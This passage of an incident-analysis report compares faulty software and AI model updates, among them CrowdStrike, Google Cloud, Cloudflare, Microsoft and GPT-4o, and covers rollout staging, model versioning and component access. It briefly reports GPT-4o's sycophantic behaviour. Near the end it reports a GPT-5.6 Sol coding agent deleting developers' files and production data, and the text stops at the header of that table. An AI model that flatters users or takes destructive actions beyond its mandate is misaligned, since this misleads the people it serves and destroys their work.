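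Google's engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new feature had a switch to turn it off, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start of the incident. The smaller regions recovered first. In the largest ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read. Google had to restart them gradually, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

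Customers learned about these events more slowly. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled its status page. Ventrata opened its own incident at 18:27 UTC and identified Google as the cause at 18:45, after Google had already turned the feature off. *Incident Review* (2025), by the software hosting company GitLab, records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption. Google closed the incident 7 hours and 27 minutes after it began, according to the copy of its log in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

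Google's report blames the lack of a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few internal projects before anyone else, and claims that a flag would have exposed the fault in testing. A flag would probably have done so only if testers had also tried a policy with blank fields. Google's region-by-region rollout missed the fault because nobody supplied such a policy during it.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

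Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a program. Customers can block requests with low scores. A configuration file lists the roughly 60 features, or traits of a request, that the model considers. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because bot operators change their methods quickly.

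Cloudflare (2025) published its account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC its engineers had changed the permissions on a database so that they could control queries more precisely. After the change, a query that listed the model's features returned some of them more than once, because it had never specified which of two underlying databases to look in. The resulting file had more than 200 entries. The program that read it, part of the proxy that passes traffic between visitors and sites, had reserved memory for 200 features and treated anything more as a fatal error. Its authors had presumably thought this limit generous. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled, which would take 60 features only to 120, so its published figures do not quite fit together.)

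Errors reached customers at 11:28. An automated test caught them three minutes later, and engineers began to investigate at 11:32, but they took two hours to become confident of the cause. Three things misled them:

- Cloudflare was changing the database cluster gradually, and only the changed part produced bad files. For a while the network received a good file or a bad one every five minutes, so it failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error.
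- Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time. It ran on another company's systems, and the failure was a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign of an attack.
- The earliest obvious symptom was trouble in Workers KV, a storage service that depended on the proxy. The team tried several remedies there first.

At 14:24 the engineers stopped the system from producing new files, and at 14:30 they sent out an old one. Customers then rushed to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, causing a second disruption from 14:40 to 15:30. The last services returned to normal at 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services independently, saw failures from about 11:30, in line with Cloudflare's timeline. A month later Cloudflare (2025) gave the length of the outage as about 2 hours and 10 minutes, but its timeline shows about three hours between the first errors and the main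 fix and is the better guide to realistic timing.

Some customers saw no errors because Cloudflare was still moving its customers from an older proxy to a newer one. The older proxy kept running despite the oversized file, but it gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked large numbers of real people. If the example insurer's claims website had used the older proxy with such a rule, policyholders could have been locked out while the site's error rate stayed normal. The fault came from a change to the file listing the features for the machine-learning model, not from a change to the model itself, and the surrounding software passed on a meaningless score.

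### Two failures in 2026

Cloudflare responded to the November outage, and to a shorter one on 5 December that affected 28% of the applications behind its network, with a programme named "Code Orange: Fail Small". The programme later caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Cloudflare staff removed these blocks by hand when a customer asked, and the programme aimed to replace such manual steps with safe, automated ones, as Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out. On 20 February 2026 a new automatic clean-up task searched for blocks awaiting removal. According to VPN Central's *Cloudflare Faces 6-Hour Global Outage from BYOIP Config Error*, the task sent an empty value where the filter should have been, and the server queued everything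 that matched for deletion.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) dates the first withdrawals to 17:48 UTC. According to VPN Central, engineers stopped the task at 18:46. Cyber Security News reported that the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes and affected 25% of the address blocks customers had brought to Cloudflare.

Microsoft had the best-documented failure of the year. Microsoft (2026) published its final report on 20 November, eight days after an outage of Exchange Online, its hosted email service, and other Microsoft 365 products, including Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The cause was a Windows defect that affected only the configuration Microsoft used on its network gateway servers, which receive customers' connections. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) dates the faulty change to July.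 The change passed load tests because Microsoft ran them on older servers with fewer processor cores and with different traffic, and it then worked for more than three months.

Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November. About 14% of the servers' capacity was offline for maintenance. At 01:07 UTC an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateways that also handled Exchange Online. Later, North American use reached its daily peak. Under this load the defect exhausted the processors and memory of some servers. Their connections moved to the remaining servers, which then failed in the same way. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reported that Microsoft's mechanism for containing such failures also failed. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

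International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November. It affected organisations including British hospitals and GP practices, Anthropic and OpenAI. An organisation that depended on either AI company's models might therefore have had a problem caused by a supplier unconnected to its AI contract.

Microsoft's engineers first looked for a surge in traffic. By 19:20 UTC they had ruled that out, and they found the cause at 00:30 on 13 November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Microsoft знайшла причину масштабного збою* (2026), whose times appear to be mostly UTC. The first repaired servers were ready at 07:20.

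Some of the damage was less obvious than missing email. ITHome's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026) reports that Microsoft was late in automatically removing malicious messages after delivery, so some users may have had dangerous mail in their inboxes for longer than usual. It also reports that some delayed messages to long-inactive personal mailboxes bounced. Windows Central had written that no email was lost, but that seems to be true only for business customers.

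### The record compared

The table uses the report's definitions, with times counted from the first failures, which for Microsoft in 2026 means the start of the outage rather than the July update. A blank means the published accounts described here contain no usable figure. Where a vendor has published only the total time a fault was live, the table gives that total as an upper limit.

| Date | What changed | Customers affected | Time to detection | Time to reversal | Time to full recovery |
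|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2010 | McAfee virus definitions | Computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3 | | | |
| 19 September 2012 | Sophos detection rule | Computers running Sophos | | | Over 58 days for some |
| 24 April 2017 | Webroot detection rule | Businesses and managed service providers | Under 13 min | Under 13 min | Over 1 day |
| 2 July 2019 | Cloudflare firewall rule | Websites on its network | Under 27 min | Under 27 min | 27 min |
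| 13 January 2023 | Microsoft Defender rule | Computers with the rule in block mode | | Corrected build next day | |
| 19 July 2024 | CrowdStrike configuration file | 8.5 million Windows devices | Under 78 min | Under 78 min | About 10 days for 99% of sensors |
| 24 April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o model | ChatGPT users | Up to 4 days | About 24 h | About 5 days |
| 12 June 2025 | Google Cloud quota policy | Google Cloud customers worldwide | 2 min | 38 min | 2 h 40 min in the slowest region, longer for some products |
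| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare feature file | Websites on its network | 3 min for the symptom, 2 h 9 min for the cause | 2 h 59 min after the first alarm | 5 h 38 min |
| 20 February 2026 | Cloudflare clean-up task | Customers with their own address blocks | Under 58 min | Under 58 min | 6 h 7 min |
| 12 November 2026 | Windows on Microsoft's gateway servers (July update) | Microsoft 365 users in over 70 countries | About 8 h for the cause | About 7 h for the first servers | 23 h 50 min for email |

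### What recurs

In eight of the eleven rows, the immediate trigger was data, such as a detection rule, a policy or a configuration file. Vendors sent this data through faster channels with fewer checks than they used for program code. This is understandable because a rule against a new attack loses value with every hour of delay, and a small file seems harmless compared with a new version of a program. In the antivirus cases and at Cloudflare in 2019, the rule itself was wrong. At CrowdStrike and Google, and at Cloudflare in 2025, the data exposed a weakness in code already running on every machine.

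That second pattern explains why staged rollouts gave less protection than they seemed to. Google released its new code region by region, then sent the policy that broke it to all regions within seconds. CrowdStrike likewise staged its sensor versions but not its configuration files. Microsoft had no single file to stage in November 2026, because a combination of load and maintenance triggered the failure months after the change. Gradual release can also make a fault harder to understand, as it did for Cloudflare's engineers when half-updated databases alternately produced good and bad files.

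A smaller but more striking group of failures came from programs mishandling unexpected input. CrowdStrike's sensor tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20. Google's code failed on a blank field, and Cloudflare's proxy failed on a file with too many entries. The clean-up task of February 2026 sent an empty value to a server that treated it as a request for everything. In each case the program could have rejected the input and carried on with what it had before.

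Google has promised to make Service Control "fail open", which means that requests will still go through if one of its checks breaks. A broken quota check might let one customer use too much, which Google can probably tolerate for an hour. A broken permission check would be more serious because it could let unauthorized requests through. Software that keeps running can also hide a fault, as when Cloudflare's older proxy kept working but gave every visitor the same wrong bot score. A vendor that makes its software more tolerant of errors will have fewer crashes but may have more faults that nobody notices.

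The antivirus failures fit this pattern less well because the updates were not malformed. The software would have needed a different safeguard, such as a list of system files that it must never remove without asking.

### Which failures get a report

These eleven events are a poor sample of all faulty updates. Less than two weeks before Webroot's failure, the antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives published *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017), which lists the false positives the laboratory had found and states that no product is immune from them. Almost none of the false positives on such lists become news, and those that do have usually struck a system file or a very large number of customers at once.

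Cloudflare appears three times in the table partly because it publishes more about its incidents than other vendors do. Surfing Complexity, a blog about how systems fail, rates its incident reports as the most detailed in the industry, and the February 2026 event was small enough that another company might have said little about it. The number of rows per vendor does not measure reliability, because a company with no rows may have good engineers or may disclose little about its failures.

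Faults that leave a service running come to light mainly when they accompany an outage. Cloudflare described the zero scores because it was investigating an outage that had stopped much of its traffic. If the older proxy had been the only one in use, customers would have had to work out for themselves why their sites were blocking visitors. The same is true of Microsoft's delayed removal of malicious mail. This is the most serious gap in the record for an organisation that relies on AI, because GPT-4o is the only row in which a faulty model kept answering.

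It is also hard to tell whether faulty updates are becoming more common. Within six days in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, the bank Chase, United Airlines and others. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes most of them to faulty upgrades. It suggests that AI tools are finding security flaws faster, which forces vendors to release more fixes. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. More changes should produce more faulty ones if testing stays the same, but six days of outages are weak evidence of a trend, and Microsoft's own outage came from a July change with no obvious connection to the increase in fixes.

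### Whether vendors learn

Cloudflare provides the best test, because it made public promises and then failed again. After the 2019 outage, according to a summary on Plushcap, it restored a protection against excessive processor use that it had removed by mistake, began to measure how much processing every rule required, and planned to move to pattern-matching software with a guaranteed running time. It then went more than six years without another outage that stopped most of its core traffic, a good result for repairs to one specific weakness. But the November 2025 outage again involved a file that Cloudflare sent quickly to its entire network, so the repairs had not ended that general habit.

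In November 2025, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' files and to add more switches for turning features off. These changes had little time to take effect before the next failure on 5 December, 17 days later. The Code Orange programme followed on 19 December, and part of it caused an outage on 20 February 2026. On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the work was complete. It maintains that the changes would have prevented both 2025 outages. This is plausible, but Cloudflare already knew what had caused them. The company once went six years between major outages, so even a year or two without one after May 2026 would be weak evidence that the changes worked.

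The failures may be getting smaller, though two events are too few to establish a trend. The December outage affected 28% of applications for about 25 minutes. The February one lasted longer but affected only a minority of a specialised group of customers.

The security vendors are harder to judge. Sophos blamed human error in 2012 and promised to correct a flaw in its detection engine, improve testing and add call-centre capacity, according to iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error*. Sophos, McAfee and Webroot do not appear in the table again, which could equally mean that they learned from their mistakes or that their later ones were too small to make the news.

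Vendors have been slower to learn from one another. Cloudflare explained in 2019 how a rule that skipped the normal rollout had disabled its network. Five years later, CrowdStrike was still sending its configuration files to all customers at once. Eleven months after the CrowdStrike crash, Google's policy change reached the whole world in seconds, and Cloudflare's feature file did the same five months later. Each company repaired the channel that had failed, but the same design was still in use elsewhere.

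Repairs also bring risks. The database change behind Cloudflare's November outage was meant to improve security and reliability, and the February clean-up task came from a reliability programme. International Business Times traces Microsoft's defect to an earlier fix for the gateway servers. A scenario in which the vendor's promised improvement causes the next failure would be at least as realistic as one in which the old bug returns.

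Windows Central concluded that similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes its list of repairs. The list includes load tests on the newest servers and separate pools of capacity for different services. Its deadlines run into the first quarter of 2027, so it is too early to check that conclusion.

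## How fast a faulty update spreads

CrowdStrike's file reached millions of computers in little more than an hour. OpenAI took about a day to roll out the new GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users. Sound updates often spread just as quickly, but the speed of a faulty update largely determines how many customers have it before anyone can stop it.

### Delivery of the CrowdStrike file

CrowdStrike's file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). In September 2024, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a US House subcommittee that the company released 10 to 12 such files every day. This one went "to all customers in one session", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

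A computer was at risk only if it ran Windows with version 7.11 or later of the sensor and was online during those 78 minutes, which ended at 05:27. CrowdStrike had released that sensor version 142 days earlier. According to IT guidance from Mount Holyoke College, a US customer, sensors set to stay one version behind are usually not much more than 30 days old. Even customers two versions behind were therefore probably running 7.11 or later by July.

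The time of day also mattered. At 04:09 UTC it was just after midnight in New York, 05:09 in London and 14:09 in Sydney. Australian offices were at work, while many British and American office laptops were presumably off. Servers and other machines that run all night were still exposed. Suppose the example insurer is in London and 30% of its 40,000 computers are on at 05:09. A faulty file released then would crash about 12,000 of them, while the same file released at 10:00 would crash nearly all 40,000. A scenario writer can therefore make the exercise much harder by moving the release five hours later.

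Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected Windows devices, made the day after the crash, works out at about 109,000 for each minute the file was live. The real pace was probably faster at the start, when computers already online fetched the file, and slower later. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) later explained that crash reports alone would give too low a count, because Microsoft samples them and collects them only from customers who agree to share them. Microsoft also estimated that under one per cent of all Windows machines were affected, but that figure understates how complete the release was, because CrowdStrike did not hold the update back from any of its customers.

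### Delivery of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI began its general rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback.

| | CrowdStrike's file | OpenAI's GPT-4o update |
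|---|---|---|
| Trial with a few customers | None | A/B test |
| General release began | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC | Thursday 24 April 2025 |
| Release complete | No separate stages; computers received it as they were online | Friday 25 April |
| Vendor knew of the fault | By 05:27 UTC | By Sunday 27 April |
| Vendor began to reverse it | 05:27 UTC | Late on Sunday, with a full rollback from Monday 28 April |

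CrowdStrike recognised the problem while it was still sending out its faulty file, so withdrawing the file protected every computer that had not yet connected. OpenAI recognised the problem with its update about two days after the rollout had finished, when stopping the release would no longer have protected anyone.

### What CrowdStrike's customers can delay

Before the crash, customers could not delay CrowdStrike's configuration files, which is why the July file took effect at once, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike promises more testing of security content updates*. CrowdStrike now releases these files in rings, or successively larger groups of computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* describes an internal release followed by one to customers who volunteer as early adopters. CrowdStrike collects data from each ring before moving a file to the next,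 and rolls the file back if it finds a problem. Customers can choose to be among the first to receive a file or schedule it for later, as The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reported.

CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, technical documentation for administrators, divides content update files into four categories: sensor operations, system-critical content, vulnerability management, and rapid-response lists of what to allow or block. For each category, a customer can join the early ring, take the general release with a delay of up to 72 hours, or stay on one version. Customers can also pause updates entirely in any category except system-critical content.

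A delay helps only if the fault appears on other computers first. If every customer chose 72 hours and nobody joined the early ring, they would rely entirely on CrowdStrike's internal release to find faults. The insurer might put 2,000 computers in the early ring, including some from every department, and delay the other 38,000 by 24 hours. A fault that crashed computers within minutes would then crash at most 2,000 of them. A fault that took a week to notice would still reach all 40,000, and the delay would make most of the insurer's computers a day late in recognising new attacks.

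### Aliases and pinned versions

Businesses that call an AI model from their own software can similarly choose between an alias and a pinned version, but the names are easy to misread.

| Name in the software's request | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-1 | An alias for the most recent snapshot of Claude Opus 4.1 |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | A pinned snapshot |
| An undated Claude name from the 4.6 generation onwards | A pinned snapshot |
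| chat-latest | A recent ChatGPT model, which OpenAI changes regularly |

An undated Claude name can be an alias or a pinned version, depending on the model's generation. In October 2025, Anthropic typically moved aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release and advised businesses to use dated versions in production software. Anthropic's *Models overview* now states that an undated name from the 4.6 generation onwards is also a pinned version, "not an evergreen pointer". A developer who knows only the newer rule could easily mistake an older alias for a pinned version.

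OpenAI designed the alias chat-latest to point to different models over time, as its *Chat Latest* warns, and its description of the model behind the alias has also changed. In June 2026 OpenAI described it as the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, and in October as the latest model available to users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. In 2025 the alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT, so business software that used that alias may well have received the sycophantic version too.

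Such changes can cause trouble even when they are not mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 28 May 2026 the company changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, the interface that business software uses, to make answers easier to read, with fewer long bulleted lists. Most readers would probably welcome that, but if the insurer's software found the date of loss by looking for the third bullet point in each summary, it could start to fail the same day.

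Pinning only postpones the change, because providers eventually withdraw old versions. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove several image models (*Deprecations*). Such notices can be confusing. One developer replied to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* to complain that the list of models due to close included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated version behind it. If the insurer waits until the last day and then moves all 20,000 daily summaries to a new version at once, it will be doing an unstaged rollout itself.

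Version rules can also differ between the companies that sell a model. Anthropic's guarantee covers its own model IDs, so a business that buys the same model through another company's platform needs to check how that platform handles versions.

### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the number of customers who receive a faulty update depends on how far the release has progressed when the vendor stops it. Let s(t) be the share of customers who have the update t hours after the release begins. If the vendor detects the fault after D hours and needs another H hours to halt the release, the share exposed is s(D + H).

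Suppose a vendor releases an update to 1% of customers for 24 hours, then to 10% for another 24 hours, and then to everyone. The table shows what happens with three hypothetical faults.

| Fault | Time to detection | Time to halt | Release stops after | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 1% |
| Failure in a nightly job | 23 h 30 min | 1 h | 24 h 30 min | 10% |
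| Behaviour regression | 72 h | 1 h | 73 h | 100% |

The vendor stops the crash with more than 23 hours to spare. It notices the nightly failure during the first stage but takes an hour to halt the release, and by then the update has spread from 1% of customers to 10%. The behaviour regression reaches every customer a day before anyone recognises it. A rule that automatically blocked the next stage while a complaint was open would have stopped the nightly failure at 1%, but it would not have stopped the regression, because nobody had complained yet.

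A stage therefore protects the remaining customers only if its bake time is longer than the time needed to detect a fault at that stage's traffic and halt the rollout. Detection takes longer in a smaller group because it produces less evidence per day. Suppose the insurer moves its summaries to a new model version on the same schedule, and the new version writes 200 summaries on the first day and 2,000 on the second. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 1.5% takes nearly 8,000 summaries. Collecting them would take less than ten hours at full volume, but about 39 days at the first stage and four days at the second, so one day at each stage is much too short.

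Stages can reduce the damage even when they fail to contain a fault, because a model does harm through each piece of work it produces. If the insurer detects the regression after 72 hours, the new version will have written 22,200 summaries (200 on the first day, 2,000 on the second and 20,000 on the third), compared with 60,000 without stages. This reduction depends on detection taking the same time in both cases. If handlers notice the problem only after three days at full volume, the staged release produces 62,200 doubtful summaries, slightly more than the 60,000 from an immediate release.

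The two main events show how much the length of a rollout stage matters. If CrowdStrike had released its file to only 1% of its customers for the first 90 minutes and still withdrawn it after 78, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. If the first stage had lasted only 60 minutes and the second had covered 10% of customers, the number could have reached 850,000. Fewer crashes would also have produced fewer reports, which might have slowed detection, though tens of thousands of computers failing together would have been hard to miss.

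The schedule in the table would have helped OpenAI little, because an update begun on Thursday would have reached everyone on Saturday, and the company recognised the problem by Sunday. A first stage of a week would have left more time, but this would have helped only if OpenAI had been looking for the right sign. Its A/B test was already a small first stage, and the results encouraged the company to continue, so more time with the same measurements might only have made it more confident.

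### The case for speed

Security vendors have a serious objection to slow releases, because customers still waiting for a new rule are exposed to attacks the vendor can already detect. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) argued that attackers are taking less time to spread from the first computer they break into to others. He compared CrowdStrike's service to community immunity, since stopping an attack on one customer helps protect the rest. Sending a rule to everyone quickly makes the most of this shared protection. The harm from a slow rule is also harder to see than a crash, because few people can tell afterwards that an earlier update would have stopped a particular break-in.

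This argument is strong against day-long stages. CrowdStrike released a new file about every two hours, so two 24-hour stages would have meant 20 to 24 files in progress at once. If computers in the first ring began to crash, its engineers could have struggled to tell which file was responsible.

The argument is weaker against short stages, which are enough to catch crashes. With two 90-minute stages, 90% of customers would wait three hours for each file, and CrowdStrike would rarely be rolling out more than two files at once. Vendors could also treat urgent files differently from routine ones. CrowdStrike said the July file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a three-hour delay would probably have done its customers very little harm.

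Microsoft already released frequent updates to its own security product in stages. In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint’s Safe Deployment Practices*, Weber (2024) wrote that Microsoft updates the product's detection rules several times a day, first on its own devices, then for early-access customers, and then gradually for everyone else. It also keeps these updates out of kernel mode and can correct problems through its cloud within minutes. Customers can choose to update critical servers less often. Weber was describing his own company's product, and a faulty Defender rule deleted customers' shortcuts in January 2023. But his account shows that frequent updates do not have to reach every customer at once.

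Meyers maintained that CrowdStrike's new rings did not weaken its protection. About six weeks after Weber's post, Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike was now applying the same safeguards to configuration files as to code, and that he did not believe this was the industry standard, Government Technology reported. He may have been right about the industry as a whole, even though Microsoft was already releasing its rules in stages. Microsoft announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (June 2025) that members of its programme for security vendors must release updates gradually, use rings and monitor the results. CrowdStrike said it had met all the new standards.

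The announcement gives no minimum bake time. A vendor with 90-minute stages would catch a file that crashes Windows, but could easily miss a rule that blocks a payroll program used once a month. Model providers can usually wait longer, because most changes to a model's style or personality are not responses to an attack. They sometimes need to act quickly too, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night, and a rushed correction can introduce a new fault.

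## How much damage a vendor component's access allows

A staged rollout limits how many customers receive a faulty update, but the harm to each customer depends on the component's access. This access includes the parts of a computer that the component can reach and stop, as well as the work that the customer runs through it. A program with few technical rights can still halt a business if every payment has to pass through it.

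### The same error at four levels

Windows runs software at two main levels of privilege. The kernel controls memory, disks and devices, and kernel-mode drivers share its memory and privileges. Ordinary programs run in user mode, each with its own memory, and must go through the kernel for anything else. The browser restricts code in a web page even further. A web service runs on the vendor's servers and only exchanges messages with the customer's computer.

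CrowdStrike's sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The table shows what the same mistake would typically do at each level of access.

| Where the code runs | Effect of the bad read | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Windows stops the whole machine | Nothing on that computer |
| Ordinary program | Windows ends the program, unless the program catches the error | Everything else, though a security product would no longer protect the computer |
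| Script in a web page | The script gets an empty value, and the page may show a blank or stop responding | The rest of the browser and the computer |
| Web service | The server process fails and customers get errors | Customers' computers, but all of the vendor's customers may lose the service |

The outcomes in the table apply when the read hits an invalid address. If the memory beyond the list held a valid address, a driver or ordinary program could keep running with a meaningless value, and a security product might then miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

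A web service has the least power over a customer's computer but can affect the most customers. A similar error caused Google's Service Control to fail in June 2025. The failure crashed no customer's computer but disrupted Google's services around the world.

### Why the crash came back after a restart

Restarting a computer often did not fix the crash caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. The faulty file was already on the disk, so the kernel driver read it again after a restart, and the next notification of interprocess communication crashed Windows again. CrowdStrike loads this driver early in startup so that the sensor can catch malware that runs before ordinary programs start. If the sensor had waited until someone logged in, staff would have had time to delete the file, but malware would also have had that time to act.

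Microsoft certifies each release of the sensor and its driver, but not the content files. CrowdStrike treats those files as configuration data so that it can respond to new attacks without changing kernel code. It was releasing 10 to 12 a day, so certifying each one would have defeated the purpose of the design.

Whether an update contains code or only data is a poor guide to its risk, because anyone at CrowdStrike who could release a data file could in effect change what ran in the kernel of customers' computers. If the example insurer lists the programs with high privileges on its 40,000 computers, it should also list the channels through which those programs receive updates.

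### The dispute over kernel access

Security vendors have good reasons to want kernel access. CrowdStrike's driver can detect when programs start and files change, and it can block a malicious program or file immediately. Kernel access also makes a product harder to tamper with, which matters because security products are an obvious first target for attackers. An attacker with administrator rights can often shut down an ordinary program, but a driver that loaded before the attacker arrived is harder to remove.

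The argument against giving vendor components kernel access is that they can cause machine-wide failures like those customers saw in July 2024. According to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, an Italian article on Microsoft's changes, any driver with kernel privileges can cause such a failure, whether or not it belongs to a security product.

Watching events and blocking them needs privileged access, but interpreting a file of patterns does not, at least in principle, and it was the interpreter that failed in July 2024. A small driver could pass events to an ordinary program that interprets them. This would keep much of the visibility and move the work most likely to go wrong to a place where a crash does less harm. Microsoft already kept Defender's frequent rule updates out of kernel mode, according to Weber. Splitting the work this way loses some speed, because events have to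 pass between the two levels, and weakens protection whenever the ordinary program is not running.

CrowdStrike accepted part of this argument in August 2024. It said it would use new user-mode functions as Windows added them, but that much work remained before a robust security product could run without any kernel driver.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft met the main security vendors in September 2024 to look for an alternative, according to IlSoftware.it. Their work led to the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets security products run as ordinary programs. Windows sends the product relevant events, and the product applies its own rules and can request that Windows block an operation. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, called the collaboration unprecedented and wrote that everyone involved appeared to recognise its difficulty. Microsoft planned a private preview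 for selected vendors in July 2025, and Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that the platform was generally available on Windows 11.

The first version covers activity involving files, processes, the Registry (the Windows settings database) and the Object Manager, which handles the references that programs use to reach system resources. IlSoftware.it's list does not include network traffic, so products that inspect traffic may still need another way to do so.

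Vendors are only beginning to move out of the Windows kernel. *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (OKdiario) names seven outside companies that worked on the platform, including CrowdStrike, Sophos and SentinelOne. Microsoft has published a timetable for eight vendors' products. Maldonado (2026), in *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus*, reports that Defender, CrowdStrike's Falcon and ESET's product have dates, but his headline, that Microsoft is closing the kernel to antivirus products, overstates the change. The security vendor Comodo had already assured customers in *Ensuring Protection & Compatibility Amid Microsoft’s MVI 3.0 Changes* that Microsoft's rules for security vendors do not ban kernel drivers. The insurer's security agent would therefore probably still have a kernel driver in late November 2026. The insurer could ask its vendor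 when that will change, what will remain in the kernel, and whether the plan covers its servers as well as its Windows 11 laptops.

The platform would probably have kept Windows running in July 2024, because only the security product would have crashed. It also has ways to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup. It would help less with the antivirus failures of 2010 to 2023 because, as IlSoftware.it notes, a security product in user mode can still hang, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule. A rule that wrongly blocked svchost.exe, as McAfee's did, could still disable Windows.

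The design also makes more security products depend on the same Microsoft code. A defect in that code could affect customers of several vendors at once, though Windows already posed that risk. Other vendors might also lose business. The head of a US reseller told CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services* that he could see less need for other companies' products if Microsoft's own were powerful enough. Another worry is that Microsoft would keep kernel access for itself. Including Defender in the timetable partly addresses this, as long as Defender gives up the same access as its rivals.

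Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026) describes another Microsoft project, a Windows mode that runs only properly signed applications, services and drivers unless someone approves an exception. This helps against unauthorised software, but it would not have prevented the crash, because Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's driver.

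### macOS and Linux

Apple began this change earlier, in 2019, when it gave security vendors an interface that reports events to an ordinary program and started to phase out other companies' kernel extensions. Users can still load these extensions on recent Macs, but only after lowering a security setting. Apple could move faster partly because it makes both the computers and the operating system, and presumably because it had less old corporate software to keep working.

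Linux leaves more of the choice to the owner and the vendor. A vendor can load a kernel module with full powers, or it can use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after a checker has examined them. The checker rejects any program that might read outside its permitted memory, so it should refuse one with CrowdStrike's missing bounds check. A flaw in the checker could still let an unsafe program through.

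### A component's place in the work

A vendor component can advise, block or act. One that advises gives people information they can ignore. One that blocks must approve something before work can proceed. One that acts changes a record, sends a payment or deletes a file without waiting for anyone.

The damage also depends on whether a component fails open, which lets work continue, or fails closed, which stops it. Google promised that Service Control would fail open. The insurer might let its address lookup fail open, because handlers can type an address themselves, but it would want its check for sanctioned customers to fail closed. That check could be a simple web service with no privileges on the insurer's computers, yet its failure would stop every payment.

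A component's formal role can understate the damage it could cause. The insurer's claim summaries only advise handlers, but if its software opens a claim only after the summary arrives, a model failure also blocks work. Handlers could read the full claim file instead. If that took ten more minutes per claim, 20,000 claims a day would need more than 3,300 extra hours, roughly the working day of 440 people. Even if the insurer planned to continue without the model, work would be very slow without those extra people.

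### Ranking AI systems by access

The same questions help to rank AI systems by how much harm a single wrong output can do before anyone steps in.

| System | What a wrong output does | Chance to catch it first | If the system stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Misleads the person reading it | The reader can check or ignore it | People work without it |
| Model whose output goes on file unread | Enters a record that other staff and software rely on | Little, until someone uses the record | Records arrive late or incomplete |
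| Agent that can delete files or run commands | Changes or destroys something immediately | None, unless a rule or a person has to approve the action | Tasks may stop halfway |

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) explains the difference between the first and last rows. A bad chatbot answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent with permission to delete files can act on its own mistake.

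The insurer's summaries fall between the first two rows. A handler reads each one but may not check it against the claim file, and the summary stays on record for the next person.

The ranking measures harm per error, not total harm. In April 2025, GPT-4o was a chat assistant, but hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, so its sycophancy could have done more total harm than an agent that wiped one laptop. An organisation with few agents and thousands of chat users should rehearse failures of both agents and chat assistants.

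### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. Sol, the most capable, could work as an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and run commands on the user's computer. Within days, three developers reported that it had destroyed data. OpenAI later explained some of the deletions, but its explanation fits some of the three reports better than others.

| Developer | Reported damage | Fit with OpenAI's explanation |
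|---|---|---|
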